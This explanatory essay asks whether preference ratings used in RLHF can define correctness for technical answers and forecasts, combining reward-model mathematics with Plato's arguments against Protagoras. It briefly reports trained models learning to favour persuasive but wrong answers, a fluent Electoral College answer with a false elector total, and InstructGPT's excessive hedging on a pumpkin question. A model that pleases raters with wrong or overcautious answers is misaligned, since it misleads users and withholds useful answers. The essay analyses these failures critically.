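# Whether preference ratings can define correctness for forecasts and technical answers

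## How preference ratings train a model, and what a standard of correctness is

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to follow a prompt. It learns to do this through pre-training on a vast body of human writing, which contains mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers may want a model to be able to describe a misconception that half of all people believe, but do not want it to assert that misconception in half of its answers on the subject. So developers train the model further, partly with preference ratings. A rater (a crowdworker, a user or a specialist) judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better, or gives a single answer a score. The developers then adjust the model to produce answers that raters are likely to prefer, usually through reinforcement learning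 from human feedback (RLHF).

RLHF is one of several methods that developers apply after pre-training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes it alongside instruction fine-tuning, which uses examples to teach a model the format of question and answer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used for subjects where a program can check the result. He associates preference training mostly with style and with qualities that are hard to quantify. But raters also judge answers to factual questions, and it is unclear whether their preference makes an answer correct or only suggests that it is. This is least clear for forecasts and technical answers, because something besides the rater's opinion appears to determine what is correct.

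### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a model for a function, a short piece of code, that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value once the numbers are in order, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even number of entries. The model produces two answers. Answer A sorts the list and returns the item just past the halfway point. Answer B returns the item in that position without sorting. For the list 1, 10, 2, 3, the correct output is 2.5, but A returns 3 and B returns 2.

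A rater compares the two, notices that B forgot to sort, and picks A. The interface may let the rater record more than this choice. *Preference Data* (Lambert) describes an early Anthropic interface with an eight-point scale for the strength of the preference and a field for notes, but the developers still reduced the scale to a binary signal before training. The training set contains only the prompt, the two texts and a mark on one of them. If several raters judge the same pair, developers first combine their verdicts, for instance by majority. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) includes this step in its outline of the process.

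Next the developers fit a reward model to many thousands of such comparisons. A reward model is usually a language model with an added final layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. To connect these numbers with the raters' choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. On the right, r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and the further A's score is above B's, the closer the probability is to 100%. Equivalently, each answer has a positive strength, e raised to the power of its score, and its probability of being preferred is its strength divided by the sum of the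 two strengths.

Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training program computes a loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and adjusts the model to lower the average loss. It does this without running either of the two functions. If A was chosen and the model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0, the loss is about 0.13. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be about 2.13 and the adjustment would be larger.

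The last step changes the language model itself. Developers want it to produce answers with high scores, but without drifting far from the model they started with, since the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it was fitted on. They therefore maximise the expected score minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution of that problem:

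π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible answer, and r(x,y) is the reward model's score for that answer. π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model, or reference model, produces y when given x, and π*(y|x) is the same probability for the best possible model under the objective. exp is the exponential function. The positive number β sets the weight of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the result closer to the reference model and gives the scores less influence. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all possible answers makes the probabilities add up to 1.

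If the reference model produces only A and B, equally often, and β is 1, the optimum produces A about 88% of the time. If β is 0.5, it produces A 98% of the time. In practice, developers can't sum over every possible text, so they approach the optimum by reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, pursues the same optimum directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The algebra and the conclusions drawn from it below are the same for both methods.

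### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. If answers A and B have rewards of 2 and 0, it predicts that raters will prefer A 88% of the time. It predicts the same for rewards of 7 and 5, or −3 and −5, so no number of comparisons between answers to that prompt could distinguish these cases.

Rafailov and colleagues state two lemmas showing that adding an amount to every reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal model, provided the amount depends only on the prompt and not on the answer. The optimal model stays the same because the added amount multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are divided by their total. The zero point of the reward scale is therefore arbitrary. Before reinforcement learning began, the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI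 model trained with RLHF, shifted the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

A comparison of two wrong answers still yields a winner. The training set records the rater's choice of A over B in the same way as a choice of a working function over a broken one. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any general sense, only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in a comparison may be incorrect. He adds, correctly, that models can still learn from such pairs. A reward model that learns from A and B that sorting is good may score a fully correct third answer, C, higher than either.

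Whether it does so depends on what raters have preferred elsewhere. Suppose the reference model produces A, B and C equally often, with β at 1 and the scores of A and B at 2 and 0 as before. If the reward model extrapolates a score of 3 for C, the correct answer, training raises C's share of answers from a third to about 71%. If it extrapolates a score of 1, perhaps because raters tended to mark down longer code, C's share falls to about 24%.

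A reward score is therefore a measure of learned preference, not the probability that an answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this point and adds that getting a probability from the score requires a separate calibration step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the reward model as a proxy, to be judged by how well it predicts new comparisons and by the behaviour it produces, and attaches no meaning to the raw score. The limitation comes from the training data. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which use much the same network but do estimate the probability that an answer is correct, because developers train them on answers labelled correct or incorrect. Comparisons can carry the same information if someone pairs a right solution to a mathematical problem with a wrong one, but a person or program must first determine which is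 right.

The size of a gap reflects how consistently raters prefer one answer and does not directly measure how much is at stake. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) describes two hypothetical pairs, one in which the better answer merely lacks an obvious spelling error, and another in which it replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Raters would choose the better answer nearly every time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign the two improvements equal importance.

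Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, fix part of this problem by letting raters reject all the answers on offer. Rejection gets a fixed score of zero, which removes the arbitrary constant. An answer then scores above zero if raters would rather accept it than reject everything. Rho and Lee wanted to improve a common use of reward models, which is to generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. On hard prompts, that answer may be only the least bad. In their experiments, the number of such failures more than doubled as N went from 1 to 32, and a version of their method that withholds unacceptable answers cut the failures by 70%. An earlier data set, HelpSteer2-Preference, had offered raters the label "Neither response is valid", but its makers dropped the pairs that received it.

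With this option, the rater of the median functions could have rejected both, but might equally have accepted A after mentally testing it on a list of five numbers, where it works. Rho and Lee describe their zero point as the labeller's threshold for "good enough", which varies with the prompt. Zero is a fixed point on a scale of acceptance, and a program that returns 3 instead of the correct 2.5 can score well above it.

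### Two senses of "relative"

Lambert described reward models as "entirely relative" in Interconnects' *costs v rewards v preferences*. He meant that they learn from pairs. "Relative" has another meaning in philosophy, and the two are easy to confuse.

A judgement can be relative in two senses. It is comparative if it places one thing against another, as in "A is better than B". It is judge-relative if it is correct for whoever makes it, with nothing further to be right or wrong about. The standard source for this second idea is the Greek thinker Protagoras. Neither sense implies the other. "The Danube is longer than the Rhine" is comparative, yet anyone who denies it is mistaken. "This soup is too salty" is judge-relative if saltiness is a matter of taste, although it doesn't compare the soup with any other soup.

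The distinction matters because the facts about training that are easiest to demonstrate concern only the comparative sense. Comparisons provably leave a constant undetermined, but it does not follow that nothing makes one median function right and another wrong. Letting raters reject every answer, or asking them for a score out of five, removes the comparison but does not settle whether an answer is correct because it seems acceptable to a rater. The expertise objection holds that correctness cannot consist in how things seem to each judge if some people judge a matter better than others. This is an objection only to judge-relativity, not to the Bradley–Terry formula.

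A judge-relative standard fits awkwardly with an ordinary reward model. A strict follower of Protagoras would want a separate scoring function for each rater, but the model's score r(x,y) depends only on the prompt x and the answer y. When two raters disagree about the same pair of answers, the fitting procedure treats their disagreement as noise around one underlying preference and gives each answer a single score for all raters.

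### Standards of correctness, and two uses of a rating

A standard of correctness is whatever makes an answer correct, as distinct from whatever helps people find out that it is correct. The definition of a median and the four numbers in the list 1, 10, 2, 3 make 2.5 the right output. A rater's reading of the code is one way to check whether function A meets that standard, and running the function is a better one. Even running it settles only the cases tried. Function A passes any number of tests on lists of odd length, but those tests don't show whether it handles lists of even length.

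People can use ratings to define correctness or as evidence of it. If ratings define correctness, the rating itself makes an answer correct, so a rater who had clear instructions and paid attention cannot have been wrong. When ratings serve as evidence, something else determines whether the answer is correct, and the rating may be mistaken. The two uses lead to different conclusions when a rating conflicts with the facts, as when a rater accepts function A and the function returns 3. Someone who uses ratings as evidence concludes that the rater made a mistake and looks for more careful raters or a way to run the code. Someone who uses them to define correctness has no mistake to explain, though raters who later see the output may change their minds.

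The mathematics of training is the same whether ratings define correctness or only provide evidence of it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that the usual procedure assumes a stable probability, for each pair of answers, that raters would prefer one to the other, and treats each recorded choice as a noisy sample of it. The paper's own hypothesis, that stress during the work may shift what raters prefer, is still untested, but its description of the assumption is accurate. Under that assumption, more ratings bring the estimate closer to what raters prefer. Concluding that the preferred answer is correct requires a further premise. If ratings define correctness, the premise is that being correct means being preferred. If ratings are evidence, the premise is that raters of this kind tend to prefer correct answers on questions of this kind,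 an empirical claim that may hold for one subject and fail for another.

Developers rarely state which premise they rely on. Coyne read several well-known papers on RLHF with a similar question in mind and found three roles for raters. Raters may extend the developers' own judgements to new cases, as in the InstructGPT team's statement, which he quotes, that "we are aligning to our preferences". They may provide evidence, either about some fact or about what a community believes or values. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave. The second role is the same as the evidential use, and Coyne assigns it questions of factual accuracy, such as whether a medication dose is correct.

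Neither of the other two roles is the defining use, though both can be mistaken for it. The InstructGPT team stated whose preferences their model was to follow, but did not claim that those preferences make a program's output correct. Coyne holds that authority gives developers reasons to act, not reasons to believe. He would have a representative body decide whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer, even though the result is a matter of fact. A vote of raters could settle what the model should say about the election without changing who won.

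### Forecasting questions and technical questions

For some prompts, it seems natural to let preference ratings define correctness. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, and contrasts this with asking who is president of the United States, which has a clear right answer. In a lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, he says more generally that developers use preferences "when there is no right answer". Thinking Machines' *Learning from Preferences*, a guide for developers, recommends pairwise feedback when there is no simple criterion of correctness that a program can compute. This condition is weaker, because a question may have a right answer that no program can compute, or that nobody can establish yet.

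A technical question here is one whose answer a test, calculation, measurement or proof could in principle check at the time of asking. For example, anyone with a computer can check in a few seconds whether the median function returns 2.5 for the list 1, 10, 2, 3, even if the rater didn't. Correctness is only part of what raters look at in such an answer. They also respond to clear comments, length and tone, and their preference may well be the final standard for those qualities. Coyne cites work that splits helpfulness into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The dispute between the defining and the evidential use concerns correctness.

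A forecasting question asks whether a named event will happen by a named date. For example, a rater in October 2026 might compare two answers to the question "Will the Bank of England cut its main interest rate by 31 March 2027?" One gives a probability of 80% with a fluent argument about inflation, and the other gives 35% with two dry sentences about how rarely the Bank has changed rates in similar conditions. The rater can prefer either answer, and the same formulas apply to that preference as to the one about the median. The Bank's decisions will determine whether the event happens, and the rater's choice has no effect on them.

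The forecast differs from the function in two ways. First, neither the rater nor any specialist could have looked up the result, because it did not exist on the day of the rating. Second, the answers were probabilities, but the outcome will be a yes or a no. A cut in February would not prove that 80% was the right number, since events with a probability of 35% still happen about one time in three. Forecasters therefore score many forecasts together under proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score for stating the probability he or she believes.

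## The case for letting preferences define correctness

Scoring a forecast against what the Bank of England later does assumes that the Bank's decision settles how good the forecast was. Someone who lets preferences define correctness rejects that assumption. The oldest case for rejecting it comes from Protagoras, a Greek teacher of the fifth century BC, whose book *Truth* opened with the claim that man is the measure of all things. Fewer than ten authentic fragments of his work survive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Protagoras* (2020), and many ancient accounts of him depend on Plato, who set out the claim mainly to criticise it.

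### Better appearances, but no truer ones

In Plato's *Theaetetus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1921), Socrates explains Protagoras's claim with the example of a wind that feels cold to one person and not to another. On this view, the wind is cold for the first person and not for the second, and neither is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Protagoras meant this to cover opinions and value judgements as well as sensations, so each person would also be the measure of whether an action is right.

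Socrates asks why anyone should pay Protagoras for lessons if nobody is ever mistaken, then gives the speech he thinks Protagoras would have made in reply. Plato set the dialogue in 399 BC, after Protagoras had died, so the speech is fiction, though it probably conveys some of Protagoras's views.

In the speech Plato wrote for Protagoras, food tastes bitter to a sick man and pleasant to a healthy one. The sick man is not ignorant, because the food really is bitter for him. But his condition is worse than the healthy man's, and a physician can change it with drugs so that food tastes pleasant again. Protagoras calls the healthy man's impressions "better than the others, but in no wise truer". A teacher improves a person's condition with words, as a physician does with drugs, and farmers do the same for plants. Whatever seems right to a city is right for that city as long as it thinks so, but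 a good orator can bring the citizens to approve of beneficial things in place of harmful ones.

Keeling (2020), in *Plato, Protagoras, and Predictions*, describes this strategy as separating wisdom from knowledge. On this view, everyone is equally knowledgeable because each person's beliefs are true for that person. Wisdom is the skill of improving other people's condition and how things appear to them, and only a few people have it. Protagoras can therefore claim to be wiser than his pupils, and charge them for it, without claiming that any of them ever held a false belief.

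### How closely this resembles RLHF

Preference-based training fits the description well. It takes the raters' choices as given and replaces answers that seem worse to them with answers that seem better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, contrasts RLHF with reinforcement learning in games and robotics, where a program learns by acting in an external environment. It calls the environment in RLHF "partly social" because the reward comes from human judgement or a learned proxy for it. A follower of Protagoras could see the developer as a kind of physician and say that training makes a model's answers better but no truer.

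The physician in the speech changes the patient and leaves the food alone, whereas RLHF changes the answers, which correspond to the food, and leaves the raters as they are. Keeling notes that the speech allows for both. An expert might replace bad things with things that are better for the patient, or might make the same things appear better. In the median example, giving the user a working function would be the first kind of improvement. Giving the user the same broken function with a more persuasive explanation would be the second, and a reward model could score it just as highly.

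In the speech, Protagoras also treats a city as a measure, as well as a person, so his view can be reconciled with a reward model that has a single score for all raters. If the pool of raters is a kind of city, the fitted score is the city's opinion, and a rater can disagree with it without being wrong for himself. Keeling points out that accepting both measures is awkward, because a religious dissident's belief about piety would be true for her and false for her community. This is less of a problem for a developer, who can choose which measure the model should follow.

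Whether preference can define correctness depends on what "better" means. According to Keeling, the speech leaves open whether the patient or some objective standard determines what counts as an improvement. The example of the orator suggests an objective standard, because he is supposed to do the city real good. Suppose a rater with a mortgage to renew prefers the answer that gives an 80% chance of an interest rate cut. Her preference settles which answer is better if "better" means the one she approves of. But if it means the one that leads her to the cheaper mortgage, the Bank's decisions settle it, and her preference is a guess about them. Only the first meaning lets preference define correctness, so a consistent defender has to rely on what raters approve of, without adding that it will also do them good.

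### When no further standard exists

Modern arguments for the view don't assume that every belief is true for its holder, and the simplest applies only to matters of taste. Lambert compares the two goldfish poems under the heading "When Preference Replaces Correctness". In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, he adds two more questions that he takes to have no right answer: which explanation is clearer, and which tone is kinder.

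The argument is strong for poems. If a critic insisted that the first goldfish poem was better, but every attentive reader preferred the second and would still prefer it after any amount of discussion, it would be hard to say what fact could make the critic right. The metre and rhymes are facts, but they count in a poem's favour only because readers care about them. Apart from readers' responses, there is nothing for the word "better" to describe, so their preference can't be a sign of some hidden quality that they might have missed.

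The same goes for the clarity of a technical answer. An explanation of the median is unclear if none of its intended readers can follow it, even if its author thinks it is clear. But the number the function returns does not depend on how readers respond.

Developers can train models on preferences even when a question has a right answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers in 2017 used human comparisons of short stretches of play to train programs for Atari games, even though those games keep a score. In his lecture, Lambert also describes preference data that developers derive from a standard of correctness. For example, they might ask a model to describe the ocean in lowercase letters, then use a program to check which of two descriptions follows the instruction. That description enters the training set as the preferred answer, although no person chose it.

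Lambert lets preference replace correctness only for questions without a right answer, and even there he describes the role of preferences in two ways. He writes in his chapter on preferences that people are used as a reward signal to obtain "an indirect metric for the target reward", and also to align the model with human preferences. The first reason treats preferences as evidence about a separate target, while the second treats them as the target itself.

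### People also write the answer keys

A defender who wants to extend the view to technical answers can argue that the supposedly independent standards also depend on people's choices. Someone has to write each test and decide which result passes. For the list 1, 10, 2, 3, the test requires 2.5 because people have agreed to average the two middle values, though they could have agreed on something else. Python's standard library includes a function called median_high, which returns the higher of the two middle values, as function A does. A is therefore a correct implementation of median_high, and it fails the test only because the test's author, like most people, uses "median" in another sense. The defender can then ask why the test author's approval should outrank that of the rater who accepted the function.

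Published evaluations of language models give this argument some support. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, measured truthfulness separately from preference, but both of its measures relied on human judgment. Labelers counted how often a model made up information in tasks where it should have used only the text in the prompt, and people graded answers to TruthfulQA, a published set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The paper reported that made-up information fell from 41% of answers with the older model GPT-3 to 21% with InstructGPT, and its evidence was that labelers noticed made-up information less often.

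In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an Anthropic paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to show that their reward models had learned to prefer good behaviour by an independent standard. They used a set of comparisons that Anthropic had published earlier, each with one answer marked as better. Their reward model agreed with the marks 86% of the time, while another team had reported that people agreed with them only 75% of the time on average. Someone who thinks preferences can define correctness may say that if a quarter of human verdicts go against the marks, the marks get their authority from the people who made them.

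In one item in the set, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The answer marked as better apologises for not knowing. The answer marked as worse describes the Electoral College fluently but gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. The total is 538. The reward models strongly preferred the fluent answer. Bai and colleagues still considered this a mistake by the models. They wrote that the example had fooled them, perhaps because a person had written it and the models had been trained only on text generated by other models.

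Approval by the people who wrote the answer key explains why an honest "I don't know" should beat a helpful answer with errors in it, since that is a judgement about what matters, but it doesn't explain why 270 is an error. The same is true of the median. People choose the definition, and they could have chosen median_high, but once they choose to average the two middle values, arithmetic fixes the result for any list. A test author who wrote 3 as the expected result would have made a mistake, and answer keys do contain such mistakes. The argument therefore shows that approval helps determine what an answer has to do, but not whether the answer does it.

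### Answers that cannot wait for an outcome

For forecasts, a defender can argue instead that a standard must be usable when the answer is due. A person who must renew her mortgage in October 2026 can't wait until 31 March 2027 to find out whether the Bank has cut its rate, and a developer who wants to train a model on the question this month can't wait either. Both can ask a rater now. On this argument, the outcome is only a later fact about the world and can't be the standard for the forecast, because nobody can apply it in time.

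The defender can add that even the eventual outcome won't show whether 80% or 35% was the right forecast in October. One possibility is that the right forecast is the one well-informed people would prefer after weighing the evidence available then. Other questions never get an outcome. Nobody will observe what inflation would have been if the Bank had cut its rate a year earlier, yet a model still has to give an answer when a user asks.

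This is the most promising of the modern arguments for extending the view beyond taste, because it is fair to judge a forecaster by what was knowable at the time. But it appeals to the preferences of well-informed people, and in some versions of people who have had time to reflect, rather than those of whichever rater saw the two answers. The defender then has to explain what these people are informed about if nothing beyond their preference makes a forecast good. A more modest explanation of the need for an answer in October is that people use a rater's judgement before the outcome because they have nothing better yet, just as they use a weather forecast before the weekend. Plato's own argument about the future starts from predictions of this kind.

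### What developers said in 2022

The developers of two early assistants described how they understood their ratings. Their papers concern models that were replaced long ago, so they aren't evidence of what the same companies do today. They are still useful because later developers adopted much of the method.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, has a section on whom the researchers were aligning the model to. They named themselves, the customers whose prompts they used, and the contractors who did the labelling. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers said they were not claiming that any of these groups was "the right source of preferences".

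Other parts of the paper suggest that the team did not think preferences could determine what is true. They generally told labelers to skip answers they lacked the expertise to judge, which would be strange if a labeler's preference made an answer correct. In training they prioritized helpfulness to the user, but for the final evaluation they asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about".

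The InstructGPT team also described a prediction that their model got wrong. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The team thought the pumpkin would very probably explode, and called the answer excessive hedging. They suspected that they had caused it by instructing labelers to reward humility about what one knows, which the reward model then learned to reward too. The team judged the answer by what would happen to the pumpkin, but if preferences defined correctness, an answer that satisfied the labelers' taste for caution could not have been too cautious.

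Bai and colleagues came closer to Protagoras's position. They mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", and wrote that they did not aim to define the words. They chose workers who wrote well and held varied conversations with the model, rather than those who most often agreed with the researchers, because they expected these workers to have better judgement about its answers. The researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues described as poor.

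Bai and colleagues gave raters the most freedom over the meaning of "helpful", but did not treat their judgement as the source of truth. They told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to choose the more helpful and honest answer, but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. Bai and colleagues explained that they had not focused on honesty because techniques other than pure human feedback might be more effective for it. They hoped for methods that would not depend on human feedback at all, since "a great many sources of truth are not based on human judgment".

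### Who holds the view, and where practice follows it anyway

Later in the dialogue, Socrates suggests that Protagoras's doctrine is most secure for qualities such as hot, dry and sweet, and that Protagoras might concede that some people know better than others what will cure them. Keeling reads this as a retreat to a narrower position. Each person remains the measure of how things taste and feel, and each city of what is just or pious, but a city can be wrong about which laws will benefit it. On the encyclopedia's broader reading, Protagoras wanted to judge opinions in general by their usefulness instead of their truth. That criterion could apply to a forecast or a piece of code, but the encyclopedia's account still requires finding what is truly useful in each case, and a rater can be wrong about that.

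None of these authors argues that preferences should define correctness for forecasts or technical answers, and it is hard to find anyone who does so outright. In practice, people are less careful. About 15% of the customer prompts in the data for InstructGPT's reward model were questions that called for an answer rather than a story or a list of ideas. The team's main measure of success was how often labelers preferred one model's answers to another's, so a reply to a factual question won whenever a labeler liked it more. The team checked truthfulness separately, but only on other material or on tasks where the prompt supplied the facts.

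*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists model evaluation and red-teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that produce harmful answers, among the settings where developers may treat human judgements as ground truth. The paper argues that many recorded ratings express no real preference. In experiments on two data sets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Because the verdicts concerned harm, the result provides little evidence about factual accuracy. But it does mean that anyone who lets preferences define correctness must first determine which ratings express a preference.

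Ranking models by preference has also become a business. Lambert reports that Arena, which began as a public site where visitors compare two anonymous answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of launching a testing service for companies. In an overall ranking built from visitors' votes, a vote on code counts the same as a vote on a poem, whether or not the voter ran the code.

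The word "calibrated" has the same ambiguity. Bai and colleagues checked whether their reward models' scores predicted crowdworkers' choices at the right rate, so that a predicted 70% preference appeared in about 70% of comparisons. Models trained only on helpfulness ratings were very well calibrated in this sense. That may be all the accuracy anyone could ask for when judging whether a tone is kind. A forecaster, by contrast, is calibrated if their 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time. A reward model could predict perfectly which interest-rate forecasts raters will like without giving any indication of what the Bank will do.

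## The expertise objection, from Plato to the rater

Plato makes two relevant arguments against Protagoras's doctrine that man is the measure of all things. He first applies the doctrine to itself, and later asks whether it can hold for predictions. The second argument is stronger and bears directly on forecasts. Both rely on the premise, introduced in the first, that people consider some people more knowledgeable than others.

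### Turning the doctrine on itself

Socrates begins with what people ordinarily believe. In war, in sickness and at sea, they treat those in charge as gods, although those in charge surpass them only in knowledge. Everyone thinks he is wiser than others in some matters and less wise in others, and everyone takes ignorance to be false opinion. Plato has Socrates conclude that some opinions must be false, because either people are right that others hold false opinions, or that belief is itself false.

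Socrates then argues that because Protagoras believes the doctrine and most people don't, it is more false than true, in proportion to the number who reject it. Erginel (2009), in *Relativism and Self-Refutation in the Theaetetus*, sets this remark aside because scholars usually regard it as weak. They have good reason to, because if truth is relative to each person and nine people in ten reject the doctrine, it is false for the nine and still true for the tenth. Likewise, if each rater is a measure, an outvoted rater is still right for herself. Developers can sensibly combine verdicts by majority if the verdicts are evidence, or if the pool of raters as a whole is the measure.

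The famous self-refutation argument requires only one person who disagrees with Protagoras. If every judgement is true, as he says, then that person's judgement that he is mistaken is also true, so his doctrine is false. Erginel accepts that this refutes the claim that every judgement is true without qualification. But Protagoras claimed that each judgement is true *for the person who makes it*. Against that claim, the argument shows only that the doctrine is false for his opponents, which he can accept.

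Scholars still dispute whether Plato has a better argument in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus*, Burnyeat, Denyer and Sedley have each reconstructed the argument so that it is valid, while McDowell and Bostock think it proves a different point, about self-defeat. Erginel defends the argument by asking whether Protagoras's doctrine applies to itself. If it does, it is true only for those who believe it, and Protagoras has given nobody else a reason to adopt it. If it is instead true whatever anyone thinks, then man is not the measure of all things, and every application of the doctrine, such as "the wind is cold for Socrates if and only if he believes it is", would be a further exception.

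Interpreters disagree about what Protagoras meant. Burnyeat reads him as a relativist, for whom a judgement is true only for someone. Fine reads him as holding that nobody can err, so that every judgement is simply true. MacFarlane (2024), in *Pinning Down Plato’s Protagoras*, argues that these labels concern different questions, since nearly all interpreters agree that Protagoras thought appearances could not be mistaken. On his account, interpreters really disagree about what two people are describing when one calls the wind cold and the other calls it warm. Each might be describing a private wind, as Fine thinks. Or both might be describing the same wind, either by giving it properties such as "cold for A" or by using terms that are true for one person and not for the other.

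MacFarlane thinks the text favours a single, public wind but doubts that Plato had the vocabulary to distinguish the last two possibilities. He also points out that the self-refutation argument can't be used to choose between the readings. On any of them, Protagoras could have escaped the argument by treating judgements about his doctrine like judgements about the wind. To block that escape, an argument would have to show a conflict within Protagoras's own beliefs.

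### Predictions about one's own sensations

The argument about the future, at 178a–179b, starts with the laws a city makes for its later advantage, which cities often fail to achieve. Socrates then widens the subject from advantage to everything that is yet to happen. He grants, for the moment, that each person has within himself the standard for judging what is white, heavy or light. He then asks whether each person also has the standard for judging what will happen, and whether something a person thinks will happen to him will happen because he thought so.

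Plato tests this on a man who expects to catch a fever and a physician who expects the opposite. Socrates asks whose opinion will turn out to be right. He also offers Protagoras a way to say both are right, which is that the man will become hot and feverish for himself but not for the physician. Theodorus, the mathematician answering for Protagoras, calls this ridiculous.

Socrates adds that a farmer can tell better than a lyre-player whether a wine will be sweet or dry. Before a piece of music is played, he says, a musician can judge better than a gymnastics trainer whether it will sound in tune, even to the trainer. And while a banquet is being prepared, the cook can judge better than a guest who knows nothing of cooking how much pleasure it will give.

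The last example is Protagoras himself, who claimed to know better than any untrained person which arguments would persuade each listener in a law court. Theodorus remembers him insisting on it, and Socrates remarks that nobody would have paid Protagoras's high fees otherwise. Protagoras must therefore admit that one person is wiser than another and that the wiser person is a measure. Socrates, who says he has no knowledge, does not have to be one.

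Keeling points out that the examples that precede the law court one all concern how things will feel, taste or sound to someone, which is where Protagoras's position looked safest. The trainer decides whether the music sounds in tune to him when he hears it, but he can be wrong beforehand about what he will decide. Plato can therefore show that the trainer's prediction may be false without appealing to any standard of good tuning beyond the trainer's own ear.

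Socrates claims more than his examples support when he says that the wise person is a measure. Keeling notes that even experts in these fields cannot predict with complete accuracy. The physician's opinion about whether a patient will become feverish is more likely than the patient's to be right, but it does not determine what happens, so the argument does not make the physician a new standard of correctness.

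### How Protagoras might reply

Theodorus never explains why the man could not be feverish for himself and not for the physician, even though Protagoras had said that one wind could be cold for one person and not for another. Keeling tries to supply the missing reason. Suppose a drinker expects a certain wine to taste dry to him tomorrow, while an expert vintner expects it to taste sweet to him. Protagoras could index each belief to the person who holds it. Then it would be true for the drinker that the wine will taste dry to him, and true for the vintner that it will taste sweet to the drinker, so neither would have a false belief.

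This removes the conflict, but it also removes the vintner's expertise, which for Protagoras is the skill of improving how things appear to other people. If the drinker's prediction that the wine will taste dry to him guarantees that it will, the vintner cannot make it taste sweet to him, even if her own prediction is true for her. To count as an expert, she must sometimes succeed in changing what he will taste.

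Keeling finds it arbitrary to suppose that the vintner's belief determines how the wine tastes to the drinker, since Protagoras would have no reason to give her belief that power rather than the drinker's own, or that of a rival vintner who agrees with him. It would also make the drinker's prediction false, which the doctrine forbids. Persuasion, the method Protagoras taught, has the same problem. If she persuades the drinker that the wine will taste sweet and it then does, his new prediction comes true, but his original one was still false. Only a drinker who had no opinion beforehand could come to enjoy the wine without anyone having been mistaken.

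A more radical reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests on Protagoras's behalf, denies that the drinker persists through time. On this view, no prediction is ever proved wrong. If the drinker believes on Monday that the wine will taste dry and finds it sweet on Tuesday, the two judgments belong to different selves, and both are right. The reply is hard to refute by pointing to Tuesday's experience, since it treats that experience as somebody else's.

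Keeling objects that this view also rules out experts. A vintner must be able to tell a customer how a wine will taste to him, but on this view that customer will no longer exist when the wine is tasted. Even if she could predict how it will taste to his successor, her prediction might conflict with the customer's own, and the original difficulty would return. Keeling makes a similar objection to the idea that everyone lives in a private world. If nobody else has access to my experiences, no physician or vintner can predict them.

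Protagoras might object instead that Plato has brought in an objective notion of benefit, when each person should decide for himself what does him good. He may have taken this idea seriously, since his pupils could apparently pay what they thought his lessons were worth rather than his usual fee. But the examples are consistent with it. The vintner only has to produce a taste that the drinker himself considers an improvement, and to do that she needs to know, better than he does, what he will taste. Keeling explains the result by separating two meanings of "better". An expert needs better beliefs, meaning ones that are more likely to be true, to produce better experiences, meaning ones that people prefer.

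Each of these replies therefore either fails to protect the doctrine or protects it by giving up Protagoras's belief in experts. Plato has shown only that Protagoras cannot consistently believe both that nobody can be wrong about his own future sensations and that some people are experts at improving how things appear to others. He has not shown which belief to give up. Keeling allows that a follower less concerned with his own reputation could drop the experts and keep the doctrine. That would be consistent, but the follower could no longer explain why a sick person should call a physician.

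### Ratings as predictions

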